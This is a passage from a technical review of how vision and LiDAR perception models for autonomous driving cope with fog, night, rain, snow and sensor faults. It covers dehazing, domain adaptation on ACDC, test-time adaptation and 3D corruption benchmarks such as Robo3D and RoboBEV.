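Restoration is attractive because engineers can leave the detector unchanged. The best dehazer in the FogDrive comparison was also the oldest, the dark channel prior from 2009. It assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains a pixel whose value is close to zero in at least one colour channel. If even the darkest value in a patch is bright, the method attributes that brightness to fog, estimates how much light the fog added, and subtracts it.

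After training on FogDrive, the modern network DehazeFormer produced images much closer to the clear originals than the dark channel prior did, but it did not help the detector more. The dark channel prior exaggerates contrast, which makes images look unnatural but may make vehicles easier to detect.

Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, repeated the test in real fog. They kept a YOLO detector fixed and changed only the dehazing method. The scores are mAP:

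| Dehazing method | Foggy Cityscapes | ACDC fog | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 37.32 | 0 |
| Contrast filter (CLAHE) | 23.83 | 37.73 | 0.06 |
| Dark channel prior | 23.69 | 35.08 | 0.29 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on other haze | 23.79 | 38.04 | 1.25 |
| DehazeFormer, trained on Foggy Cityscapes | 25.57 | 35.63 | 1.25 |

DehazeFormer, trained on Foggy Cityscapes, brought the detector back to its clear-weather score of 25.60 on that dataset. In real fog, both DehazeFormer and the dark channel prior made detection worse. DehazeFormer may have adapted to the even density and uniform airlight of the fog in Foggy Cityscapes. This is more plausible than Aryashad and colleagues' explanation that it adapted to synthetic fog that ignores depth, because the fog in that dataset does depend on depth. The dark channel prior also has an advantage in simulated fog, because it inverts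 the formula that produced the fog.

The best improvement in real fog was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance on a small validation set. The method that achieved it took 1.25 seconds per image on a graphics card from 2018, and a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres in that time. Newer hardware would be faster, but a camera that delivers twelve images a second leaves about 0.08 seconds to process each one, including the time to run the detector.

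Restoration can also introduce errors in individual images even when average performance improves. In an example from *TaskGuard* (2026), the detector correctly found a cow in a rainy image, but after a program removed the rain, it reported a horse with higher confidence. *TaskGuard* proposes deciding for each image whether to use the restored version.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, traced such errors to the detector's sensitivity. They measured how much each network's output changes when the haze changes slightly, and found that the detector's output changed nearly ten times as much as the restoration network's. The exact ratio means little, since one network outputs colours and the other boxes. Still, a detector has to make yes-or-no decisions, so a small artefact can change a box's class. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a single backbone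 to restore images and detect objects at the same time, which makes its features less sensitive to haze.

Restoration helps a detector less if it has already trained on fog. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that dehazing mainly helped drone detectors that had trained only on clear images.

### Pretrained backbones

A backbone pretrained on a very large and varied image collection relies less on the driving data. The collection almost certainly includes blurred photographs and ones taken at night or in snow, so the backbone has already learned features that remain useful in these conditions. This only loosely counts as training without data from the target conditions, but it requires no new recordings or labels.

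In the tests by Pathak and colleagues, for example, the detector GLEE was much more robust with the large EVA-02 backbone than with ResNet-50. The kind of pretraining seems to matter as well as the backbone's size. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, found that the kind of pretraining mattered more than the number of parameters or the decoder design for segmenting outdoor scenes. In *ICM* (2026), replacing an older transformer backbone with DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled images, clearly improved results on ACDC, although the method also trained on unlabelled ACDC images.

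Such a backbone usually raises clean accuracy, so its drawback is the extra computing time the car needs for every frame. Stylisation and simulated fog add computing time only during training.

### The 2026 UG2+ challenge

UG2+ is a recurring competition on computer vision in poor conditions. In Track 2 of the 2026 competition, entrants used the WeatherProof dataset to build segmentation networks that can handle rain, snow, fog and haze. The dataset's images come from fixed outdoor cameras and cover 513 training scenes and 38 test scenes. The training set includes real bad-weather images, so the difficulty is mostly in generalising to unfamiliar places.

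Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, found that validation scores were a poor guide to test scores:

| Network | Parameters | Validation mIoU | Test mIoU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 82 million | 65.7 | 49.9 | 15.8 |
| SegMAN-S with their training recipe | 31 million | 66.4 | 59.9 | 6.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives the SegFormer gap as 16.1.) The training recipe starts from a network pretrained on ADE20K and uses equal parts clear and degraded images. It draws scenes with equal probability, so a scene with 600 images does not outweigh one with 15, and adds simulated blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare to half of the clear images. Adding these effects to every clear image lowered the validation score from 66.4 to 64.5, below the 65.7 achieved without them.

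Many other ideas failed. Changing the decoder or adding a restoration stage before segmentation lowered the score by 0.5 to 3 points, although Xu and colleagues do not give the exact figure for the restoration stage. Forcing the network to produce similar features for the clear and degraded versions of a scene also lowered the score. SegMAN-L, with 93 million parameters, scored only 63.5 on the validation set.

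Xu and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters more than the size of the network, but their evidence is thin. The two networks with test scores differ in architecture as well as in size and training, and only training both with the same recipe would separate these effects. They also attribute the same rise in validation score, from 62.9 to 66.4, to pretraining, sampling and simulated weather in one table and to small modules added to the backbone in another. The last 0.7 points of that rise brought no improvement on the test set.

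Adding real bad-weather images to the clear images used for fine-tuning raised the network's validation score less than one might expect, from 59.3 to 62.9.

The test scores are also higher than the same networks could achieve in a moving car. For each scene, Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions over all its images, which show the same view in different weather. A moving car can't do this because its cameras capture each view in only one kind of weather.

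The winning entry in the 2024 round, also on WeatherProof, used InternImage, a large pretrained backbone, together with text descriptions of the weather, additional training images and an ensemble of networks. This result weakens the case that large networks are the problem. They may overfit to 513 scenes but still do best when they have more training images.

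## Adapting a model trained in clear weather to ACDC without labels

A car camera can record thousands of rainy images in an afternoon, but labelling them by hand takes far longer. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses such images without labels. In the usual test, a network trains on labelled Cityscapes images and on the 1,600 ACDC training images without their labels. Researchers then compare its ACDC score with those of a source-only model, trained on Cityscapes alone, and a network trained on ACDC's labels.

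### Self-training

Most of the successful methods use self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023), in *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies*, describe a version on which much later work builds. It uses two copies of one network, a teacher and a student, and repeats four steps:

1. The student trains on a labelled Cityscapes image in the ordinary way.
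2. The teacher segments an ACDC image, and the most probable class at each pixel becomes that pixel's "pseudo-label".
3. The student trains on an altered version of the same ACDC image, with changed colours, added blur and objects pasted in from Cityscapes. It treats the pseudo-labels as correct, but they count less if the teacher was unsure.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

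The weighting in step 3 applies to whole images. If the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold at 60% of the pixels, every pseudo-label in the image gets a weight of 0.6. Images with fewer confident pixels therefore count less, but all pixels within an image count equally, even those where the teacher's confidence is low.

Step 4 makes the teacher a moving average of the student:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

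With α = 0.999, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's at each step, so a mistake the student learns from a single image hardly affects the teacher. The student improves by learning to reproduce, on a harder image, what the teacher predicted on an easier one.

The weakness of self-training is that it reinforces confident errors, and there are no ACDC labels to correct them. Suppose the teacher gives a patch of night sky a probability of 0.7 for "road" and 0.3 for "sky", so the pseudo-label is "road". The student's loss is smallest when its probability for "road" is 1, so training pushes that probability up from 0.7, and the teacher's probability rises too. Once it passes the confidence threshold, the weight of the whole image rises, which gives the wrong label more influence.

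Adaptation seems able to raise a model's mIoU while making it worse at recognising road and sky. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepLab-v2, an older convolutional network, has an IoU of 71.9 for road and 44.2 for sky on ACDC when trained only on Cityscapes. *Refign* (Bruggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) lists scores for DACS, a self-training method that uses the same architecture. DACS has a higher mIoU (41.2 against 38.0), but its IoU is only 58.5 for road and 36.3 for sky. The training details may differ, but a model that recognises the road less well is not clearly better for driving, even if its mIoU is higher.

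### Better networks and a second view

DAFormer (Hoyer et al., 2022) replaces DeepLab-v2 with SegFormer's transformer backbone and a decoder that combines features from several levels. Because a stronger network can overfit more easily to Cityscapes, Hoyer and colleagues changed the training in three ways. They show the network images with rare classes more often, because classes it learns late stay weak and the teacher's labels then reinforce the bias. They add a penalty that keeps the features of objects such as trains and buses close to those the backbone learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also start with a low learning rate so that the first steps do not destroy these features.

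Self-training needs so much memory that earlier methods either shrank the images, which erases distant pedestrians, or cropped them to small pieces, which removes the surroundings. HRDA instead processes a large section of the image at half resolution and a smaller section inside it at full resolution, and learns which of the two predictions to use in each region. Full resolution helps with poles and distant people, while half resolution can be better for nearby pavement because it hides fine texture that differs between cities. On the ACDC test set, DAFormer scores 55.4 and HRDA 68.0.

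Refign attacks the confident errors directly by using the clear-weather photograph that ACDC provides for each bad-weather image. The two photographs never match exactly, so a separate network estimates how far each pixel has moved and how certain the match is. The program then shifts the clear-weather prediction into place and blends it with the bad-weather one:

refined prediction = (1 − w) × bad-weather prediction + w × clear-weather prediction

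In the example of the night sky, suppose the clear view gives 0.05 for "road" and 0.95 for "sky", and w is 0.6. The refined probabilities are 0.31 for "road" and 0.69 for "sky", so the pseudo-label changes to "sky". The weight w is larger when the match is certain and when the network's confidence on the bad-weather image is still low. Cars and people have usually moved between the two drives, so their matches are uncertain and the clear view changes their probabilities little. Road and sky also produce uncertain matches because they have little texture, but Refign still gives the clear view a large weight where both views show large, fixed parts of the scene.

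On ACDC's validation images, averaging the two predictions without alignment gave an mIoU of 26.8, less than half of what DAFormer reaches without a second view. Alignment raised it to 48.7, accounting for the certainty of the match raised it to 58.3, and the remaining parts raised it to 65.0.

On the test set, Refign raised DAFormer's score from 55.4 to 65.5. Over half of this gain comes from three of the 19 classes: sky rose from 51.3 to 95.7, road from 58.4 to 89.5 and traffic lights from 30.0 to 63.2. The score for people rose only from 58.3 to 62.1, as expected, because the clear photograph shows different people or none. The method adds no computation in the car, but it requires driving every training route a second time on a clear day.

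Refign's tuning also used labels. One setting controls how quickly w shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and Bruggemann and colleagues compared five values of it on ACDC's labelled validation images. The mIoU ranged from 59.2 to 65.0, and an engineer without labels could not have known which value to choose.

### The 2026 methods

HeuSCM, a self-paced method by Wang, Chen and colleagues, starts from Refign but combines Cityscapes and ACDC images differently. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning repeatedly ranks the 19 classes, and HeuSCM uses the ranking to choose which Cityscapes objects to paste into ACDC images. The scheduler's reward needs no labels. It is high when a class has similar features in both datasets and different features from other classes, and it gives extra weight to classes that are performing poorly.

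With HRDA, HeuSCM reaches 72.9 on the test set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra*, report 73.0 for a method that learns to restore and segment images together. The scores depend far more on the network than on the method:

| Method | DeepLab-v2 | DAFormer | HRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own baseline | 38.0 (not adapted) | 55.3 | 68.0 |
| Refign | 48.0 | 65.5 | 72.1 |
| HeuSCM | 58.7 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
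| Ultra | 58.6 | 65.5 | 73.0 |

With DAFormer and HRDA, the newer methods gain less than a point over Refign, which could be chance. The 10.7-point lead on the test set with DeepLab-v2 is also doubtful, because HeuSCM beats Refign by only 0.3 points on the validation set with this network (56.1 against 55.8). Refign's test score dates from 2022, so the lead probably comes from newer training settings rather than the scheduler.

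Ultra is designed to prevent a loop in which restoration adds a plausible texture that isn't in the scene, segmentation labels it, and the label then guides the restoration. Before passing information from one task to the other, the program simulates a training step with and without it, and lets it through to the extent that it helps. For segmentation, helping means that the network becomes more confident and agrees better with its pseudo-labels, so a confident error easily passes this test. In the DAFormer version, all of Ultra's components together raised the validation score from 65.0 to 65.6.

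### Comparing like with like

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing*, report an mIoU of 49.5 on ACDC and describe this as better than the state of the art, including Refign. They used DeepLab-v2 with a ResNet-101 backbone and compared it with Refign's DeepLab-v2 result of 48.0, although Refign reaches 72.1 with a different network. The comparison is legitimate, but it doesn't make 49.5 a good score in 2026, and HeuSCM does better even with DeepLab-v2.

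The gain over the unadapted model is no more reliable as a measure, because papers report different scores for that model. Fan and colleagues report a gain of 20.7 points over their unadapted DeepLab-v2, which scored 28.8. Measured against the 38.0 that other papers report for the unadapted network, the gain would be 11.5 points.

A strong network can also do well without adaptation. *FRIEREN* (2025) starts from a model that scores 81.9 on Cityscapes and, without training on any ACDC images, 61.9 on ACDC. The ACDC score is higher than DAFormer's after adaptation, although the evaluation images may differ. Self-training then added 4.2 points. Much of the rise in published scores from 38 to 73 therefore reflects general progress in segmentation. Hoyer and colleagues give some idea of how much, for the easier task of adapting from video-game images to Cityscapes. Changing only the backbone raised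 DACS from 52.1 to 58.2, and DAFormer's other changes raised the score to 68.3.

### How much the labels are still worth

*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) compares adapted networks with supervised ones. The table below adds Refign, HeuSCM and the source-only HRNet from the ACDC paper. All scores are mIoU on the test set.

| Network | ACDC labels | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
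| HRNet, source-only | no | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRDA | no | – | – | – | – | 68.0 |
| Refign with HRDA | no | – | – | – | – | 72.1 |
| HeuSCM with HRDA | no | – | – | – | – | 72.9 |
| WA²Net | no | – | – | – | – | 73.8 |
| HRNet | yes | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| LiDSeg | yes | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Mask2Former | yes | – | – | – | – | 77.3 |
| ViT-Adapter | yes | – | – | – | – | 78.4 |

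The best adapted network is 1.2 points behind the supervised HRNet, an older convolutional network, and 3.5 to 4.6 points behind supervised transformers. Supervised scores are not a strict upper limit, since DeepLab-v2 scored 55.3 with ACDC's labels but 58.7 without them under HeuSCM. The older supervised networks evidently had weaker training recipes.

Night is probably still the largest problem for adapted networks too. HRDA scored only 55.9 on the night images of Dark Zurich after adapting to that dataset. Leta and colleagues suggest that night is difficult because its effects vary more between the channels of the data. Fog, rain and snow change the channels in much the same way, with a correlation above 0.8, so a network can learn a common correction. At night the correlation is about 0.5, because sensor noise, street lamps and headlights affect the image unevenly.

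A good score on one dataset may not carry over to another. After adapting to Dark Zurich, Refign with DAFormer scored 56.2 on that dataset, nearly 14 points more than the older method MGCDA (42.5). On night images from BDD100K, to which neither had adapted, Refign scored 35.2 and MGCDA 34.9. BDD100K's unreliable night labels may explain some of this. But both networks had adapted to Swiss streets and one camera as well as to darkness, so a carmaker would need unlabelled recordings from its own cameras in every region where it sells cars.

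### Detectors and feature alignment

Researchers first adapted detectors with a different method, adversarial feature alignment. The best-known example is DA Faster R-CNN, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*. They added small classifiers that are trained to predict from the detector's features whether an image is clear or foggy. The backbone receives the classifiers' gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns features that make them fail. If even a good classifier cannot distinguish clear images from foggy ones by these features, the part of the detector that predicts boxes should work equally well on both.

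"Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild" adds two classifiers to a detector to predict which dataset an image comes from. One uses the features of the whole image and the other uses the features of each proposed object, and an extra loss term encourages their predictions to agree. Training on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled Foggy Cityscapes images raised the detector's mAP in simulated fog from 18.8 to 27.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

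This test suits the method unusually well because the foggy and clear training images show the same scenes and so contain the same objects. If real foggy recordings contained fewer cyclists, matching the two sets of features could push the features of some pedestrians towards those of cyclists. Fan and colleagues make the related criticism that matching the overall distributions does not keep the classes apart. In segmentation, two adversarial methods, AdaptSegNet and ADVENT, scored 33.4 and 32.7 on ACDC with DeepLab-v2, below the 38.0 usually given for the unadapted network. Hoyer and colleagues chose self-training partly because adversarial training is less stable.

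Newer detectors also use self-training, but they still perform poorly on real images. Wang, Li and colleagues adapted detectors from clear BDD100K images to ACDC. Adding Ultra to 2PCNet, a teacher–student method designed for night, raised its mAP from 16.6 to 18.9 overall and from 6.0 to 7.7 for small objects. They report no source-only score, so it is unclear how much 2PCNet itself had gained from adaptation.

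### Adapting while the car is driving

The methods so far all adapt a network before deployment. Test-time adaptation keeps updating it on the road, using the images from the camera. This is attractive because no training set covers every mixture of rain, spray and dusk. It is also harder, since the images arrive in order, the weather keeps changing, and the original labelled data may not be available in the car. Small errors can build up as the network trains on its own wrong predictions. The network can also lose what it learned earlier, so that an hour of adapting to snow makes it worse on a dry road.

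In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), which introduced CoTTA, Qin Wang and colleagues measured how errors build up during adaptation. They ran a SegFormer network trained on Cityscapes through ACDC images of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. Without adaptation, the average mIoU was 56.7. Tent, an earlier method that adjusts a few weights to make predictions more confident, also averaged 56.7 in the first round but fell to 47.8 by the tenth. Its mIoU on the night images fell from 40 to 30.

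CoTTA stayed at about 58.6. It uses a moving-average teacher, and when the teacher's confidence is low, it averages the predictions over several altered versions of the image. At every step it also resets a small random share of the weights to their original values, which limits how far the network can drift. The gain is only 1.9 points, and averaging over altered images takes time that a car may not have. The sequence also contains no clear weather, so the test does not measure whether the network still works in clear conditions after adapting.

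Later methods restrict the changes further. EcoTTA (2023), for example, freezes the original network, trains only small added parts, and penalises predictions that stray too far from those of the frozen network. These protections may not last. In *RDumb* (2023), Press, Schneider and colleagues tested image classifiers on much longer sequences of changing corruptions. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Resetting the network at regular intervals worked at least as well as the more sophisticated methods.

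### Whether anyone could certify it

The main objection to test-time adaptation is that safety evidence applies to the network engineers tested, and a car that has adapted to an hour of rain is running a different one. Two identical cars would end up with different networks if one drove in Norway and the other in Spain. After a crash, investigators could not reproduce the error unless the car had stored its weights or every image since the last reset.

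The objection does not apply to DAFormer, HRDA or Refign. With these methods, a manufacturer can collect unlabelled images, adapt the network in its own data centre, test the result on labelled images and send the same fixed version to every car. The test set still needs labels, but far fewer than a training set would.

Defenders of test-time adaptation can reply that a fixed network does not guarantee safety either, because the weather still changes. They can also propose certified limits, under which the car adapts only a few weights, returns to the tested version at every start, and runs the original network alongside as a check. These limits would make crashes easier to investigate, but without labels the car still could not measure whether its last update helped. If the two networks disagree about a dark shape on the road, their confidence is a poor guide to which is right, because self-training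 also raises confidence in errors. A cautious system could brake whenever either network detects a person, but it would then also brake for both networks' false alarms.

For now, the benefit of test-time adaptation hardly justifies the trouble. CoTTA gained 1.9 points on the road sequence, whereas Refign, which adapts the network before deployment and then keeps it fixed, gained 10 over DAFormer. The networks and test images differ, but a manufacturer would need a much larger gain from test-time adaptation before it made sense to give up a fixed network that it can test in full.

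## Robo3D, RoboBEV and KITTI-C, which corrupt LiDAR and multi-camera data

The networks in the adaptation experiments process one image at a time. A research car like those used to record nuScenes combines six cameras with a LiDAR, and it can fail in ways that a single image cannot show. Since 2022, several groups have built benchmarks that simulate these failures for 3D detectors. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022), an early example, covers only LiDAR. Later benchmarks also degrade the camera images and disturb the timing and alignment of the sensors.

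### Faults of LiDARs and sensor combinations

A LiDAR contains a stack of lasers (32 in nuScenes, 64 in KITTI), and each one traces a ring of points around the car. Dirt on the scanner can block some of these beams. The benchmarks simulate this, as well as crosstalk (false points from other cars' LiDARs) and incomplete echoes (missing points on dark surfaces such as black paint).

A car's movement distorts its LiDAR scans. The nuScenes scanner rotates 20 times a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres during one rotation. Software corrects for this by shifting each point according to the car's recorded movement, so an error in that record distorts the whole point cloud.

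Sensor fusion also requires knowing which pixel each LiDAR point belongs to. If a bump turns a camera by one degree, a point 50 metres away ends up about 0.9 metres off, possibly on a different object. A delay between the sensors has a similar effect, since a car crossing the road at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Cameras can also drop frames or stop working.

Four benchmarks cover most of these faults. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) corrupts both LiDAR and camera data. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrupts only LiDAR data, and *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) corrupts only camera images. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on detectors that combine the two sensors.

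| Benchmark | Test sets | Corrupted data | Corruptions | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI-C, nuScenes-C, Waymo-C | LiDAR, cameras | 27 (24 in KITTI-C) | 5 |
| Robo3D | KITTI-C, SemanticKITTI-C, nuScenes-C, WOD-C | LiDAR | 8 | 3 |
| RoboBEV | nuScenes-C | cameras | 8 | 3 |
| MultiCorrupt | corrupted nuScenes | LiDAR, cameras | 10 | 3 |

Three different test sets share the name nuScenes-C, and two share the name KITTI-C. In papers, these names usually refer to the version by Dong and colleagues or, for camera-only detectors, to RoboBEV. Scores on corrupted data differ between these versions. The camera-only detector BEVFormer has an NDS of 51.7 on clean data in both, but in fog it scores 45.4 on Dong and colleagues' version and 40.7 on RoboBEV. In snow it scores 15.6 and 18.6, respectively.

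### Twenty-seven corruptions in five groups

Dong and colleagues sort their corruptions by cause:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather | snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | seven for LiDAR (such as crosstalk, missing points and a reduced field of view), three kinds of image noise |
| Motion | faulty motion compensation, fast-moving objects, motion blur |
| Object | eight changes to individual objects, such as missing points or a distorted shape |
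| Alignment | sensors misaligned in space or in time |

KITTI-C leaves out three of them because KITTI has no timestamps or position data for each frame and labels only the area in front of the car. The study tested 11 detectors on KITTI-C, 10 on nuScenes-C and 3 on Waymo-C. These are some of the mAP scores on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels:

| | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | FUTR3D (both) | TransFusion (both) | BEVFusion (both) |
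|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise in images | 15.0 | – | 55.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise in LiDAR | – | 45.8 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 60.6 |
| Faulty motion compensation | – | 11.0 | 31.9 | 9.0 | 27.6 |
| Average of all that apply | 22.8 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 61.0 |

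Camera-only detectors lost more than 40% of their accuracy on average, while the other detectors lost less than 20%. These averages are not strictly comparable, because each detector was tested only on the corruptions that affect its sensors, but the gap in snow is so large that the difference in corruptions hardly matters.

Fusion detectors have the highest scores here, but adding a camera does not always help. On KITTI-C, the LiDAR-only detector PV-RCNN falls from 84.4 to 79.5 in fog, while Focals Conv, which also uses a camera, falls from 85.9 to 44.6. Dong and colleagues explain that a clean image helps a detector cope with a noisy point cloud, but when both are degraded, errors from both inputs harm a fusion detector. The nuScenes-C results fit this explanation less well, since all three fusion detectors beat CenterPoint in fog.

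Robustness also depends on how a detector combines the sensors. FUTR3D relies more on images than TransFusion does, so it loses more accuracy under image noise but keeps far more of its accuracy when motion compensation fails.

The study's best-known finding is that motion corruptions do the most damage. On nuScenes-C, they make LiDAR-only detectors lose over half of their accuracy and fusion detectors about 30%. Much of this loss comes from faulty motion compensation, while motion blur lowers BEVFusion's accuracy by less than 4 points. The compensation errors are very large. The benchmark adds noise of 0.02 to 0.10 to the car's rotation, or roughly 1 to 6 degrees. At the middle level, a point 50 metres away moves by about 3 metres, which exceeds three of the four distance limits that nuScenes uses to match detections to labelled objects. A car's motion sensors should rarely be that wrong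 over a fraction of a second. The result therefore shows that detectors depend on good motion data, but not that motion is a greater danger on the road than snow.

Weather harmed LiDAR and fusion detectors much less on nuScenes-C than on KITTI-C, where every detector lost more than 35% in snow and rain. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the rainy drives in the nuScenes training data. That cannot be the whole reason, because BEVFormer was trained on the same drives and still lost 86% in snow. KITTI's matching rule is also stricter, and the two test sets use different programs to simulate snow in the point cloud.

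The main KITTI-C results cover only cars. For pedestrians, PV-RCNN's AP hardly changes in snow (53.0, against 54.5 on clean data) but falls to 0.7 in fog. In real dense fog, Hahner and colleagues measured an AP of about 42 for the same architecture. Their training data and scoring differ from KITTI-C's, but the simulated fog probably lowers AP more than real fog does.

### Corruption error and resilience rate

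Robo3D and RoboBEV use two scores similar to those of the 2D benchmarks. The corruption error (CE) is similar to Kamann and Rother's corruption degradation. It sums a detector's errors (1 − score) under one corruption over the three severity levels and divides the total by that of a reference detector. The resilience rate (RR) is the share of its clean score that a detector keeps, which is rPC for a single corruption. Averaging over all eight corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, and the mean resilience rate (mRR), where higher is better.

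RoboBEV uses NDS as the score and DETR3D as the reference. In fog, BEVFormer's NDS falls from 0.517 to 0.407 and DETR3D's from 0.422 to 0.391. BEVFormer's corruption error is therefore 0.593/0.609, or 97%, slightly better than DETR3D's 100%. But its resilience rate is 0.407/0.517, or 79%, much worse than DETR3D's 93%. The two measures rank the models differently because BEVFormer has the higher NDS in fog, but its NDS drops more than three times as much.

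The extended study, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, covers 33 models, three of which also use LiDAR. The table adds the mean NDS under corruption, which is the clean NDS multiplied by the mRR:

| Detector | Clean NDS | NDS under corruption | mCE | mRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 | 92.9% | 64.5% |
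| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 31.3 | 98.0% | 60.4% |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 100.0% | 70.8% |
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 | 100.0% | 55.0% |
| BEVFormer-S (small) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 114.4% | 76.9% |

BEVFormer-S, a small version that uses only the current frame, has the highest resilience rate but by far the lowest score under corruption. The corruption error is therefore more useful for choosing a detector. The resilience rate helps show how much of an improvement on clean data remains under corruption. For example, Sparse4D is 12 points better than DETR3D on clean images but no better on corrupted ones.

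### Which designs hold up

Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors are more robust if they do not estimate depth explicitly. A detector such as BEVDet estimates a distance for every pixel and uses it to place image features on the bird's-eye view map, so a wrong distance puts the features in the wrong place. The depth estimates of BEVDepth, a related detector, changed most in snow and darkness, the corruptions that also reduced its accuracy most.

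This explanation is plausible, but differences in image resolution and pretraining confound the comparison. Most of the depth-based detectors received images of 704 by 256 pixels, while most of the others received 1600 by 900 and started from a backbone pretrained for 3D detection. Giving BEVDet such a backbone raised its mRR from 53% to 56%, still well below DETR3D's 71%. The study did not test BEVDet at the higher resolution.

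Using earlier frames can help when cameras fail, because an object that a failed camera misses may have been visible a moment earlier. When cameras stopped working, SOLOFusion kept 71% of its NDS with short and long histories combined, and 65% with either alone. However, some detectors that use earlier frames did no better than those that use only the current frame.

The earlier finding that transformer backbones are more robust in 2D detection and segmentation evidently does not carry over to every 3D detector. In darkness, BEVDet kept 12% of its clean score with a Swin transformer and 29% with ResNet-50.

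Robo3D tested 34 LiDAR detectors and segmentation networks on fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk, incomplete echoes and a change of scanner. Kong and colleagues found that networks that divide space into small cubes (voxels) usually do better than those that flatten the point cloud into an image. One explanation is that a point can move slightly without leaving its voxel.

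The ranking of networks depends on the dataset. GFNet, a segmentation network that works partly on flattened point clouds, had a mean corruption error of 109% on SemanticKITTI-C but 93% on nuScenes-C, the best of the 12 networks there. Its corruption error for crosstalk was 199% on SemanticKITTI-C and 45% on nuScenes-C. A manufacturer with a different scanner could not safely rely on either ranking.

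### When one sensor fails completely

Xie and colleagues took fusion detectors trained with both cameras and LiDAR and simulated the failure of one sensor at a time. For camera failure, they turned every image black. For LiDAR failure, they kept only the points in a 90-degree sector in front of the car, because every detector's NDS fell to zero with no points at all.

| Detector | Available during the test | mAP | NDS |
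|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, trained with both | both | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| BEVFusion, trained with both | LiDAR only | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| BEVFusion, trained with both | cameras, a quarter of the LiDAR view | 7.9 | 33.4 |
| BEVFusion, trained with cameras only | cameras | 35.6 | 41.2 |
| TransFusion, trained with both | both | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| TransFusion, trained with both | cameras, a quarter of the LiDAR view | 3.4 | 34.7 |

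BEVFusion's mAP falls by 6 points when it loses the cameras and by 61 points when it loses most of the LiDAR view. With most of the LiDAR view gone, it scores less than a quarter as much as the same design trained without LiDAR, even though it still receives some LiDAR points.

Training probably explains this. LiDAR measures distance directly, so relying on it is the quickest way for a network to reduce its errors. Because LiDAR data is always present during training, the camera branch learns only to add details to objects that LiDAR has already located, not to locate them by itself. The layers that combine the two were also never trained on an empty LiDAR map, so their output for one may be meaningless. TransFusion depends on LiDAR by design, since it uses the point cloud to choose where to look for objects.

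The reduced field of view in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Across its five severity levels, the LiDAR covers an average of 42% of the full circle, while the six cameras still cover all of it. BEVFusion keeps 40% of its mAP, about what one would expect if it detected hardly any objects in the area that only the cameras cover.

Most of this failure does not show up in NDS. After losing LiDAR, TransFusion has a higher NDS than BEVFusion but less than half its mAP. NDS measures errors in position and speed only on matched boxes, and the few objects the detectors still find are mostly those with LiDAR points. mAP accounts for only 4 points of BEVFusion's NDS of 33.4.

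A fusion model given degraded camera images can also perform worse than a model that uses only LiDAR. With darkened images and intact LiDAR, BEVFusion's NDS was 67.9, compared with 69.3 for a version trained on LiDAR alone.

MultiCorrupt suggests that training with missing sensors may make fusion detectors more robust. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five fusion detectors under ten corruptions, and CMT kept the most accuracy. During training, CMT sometimes receives data from only one sensor, so each branch has to learn to work without the other. SparseFusion, which came second, runs separate detection branches for camera and LiDAR and exchanges little information between them. TransFusion was especially sensitive to corrupted LiDAR data. CMT and SparseFusion also differ from the other detectors in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training with missing sensors.

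M-BEV uses a similar method for camera-only detectors. It hides some camera images during pretraining and teaches the network to reconstruct them. This raised the detector PETR's NDS from 23.5 to 27.6 when cameras failed.

### Training LiDAR networks for robustness

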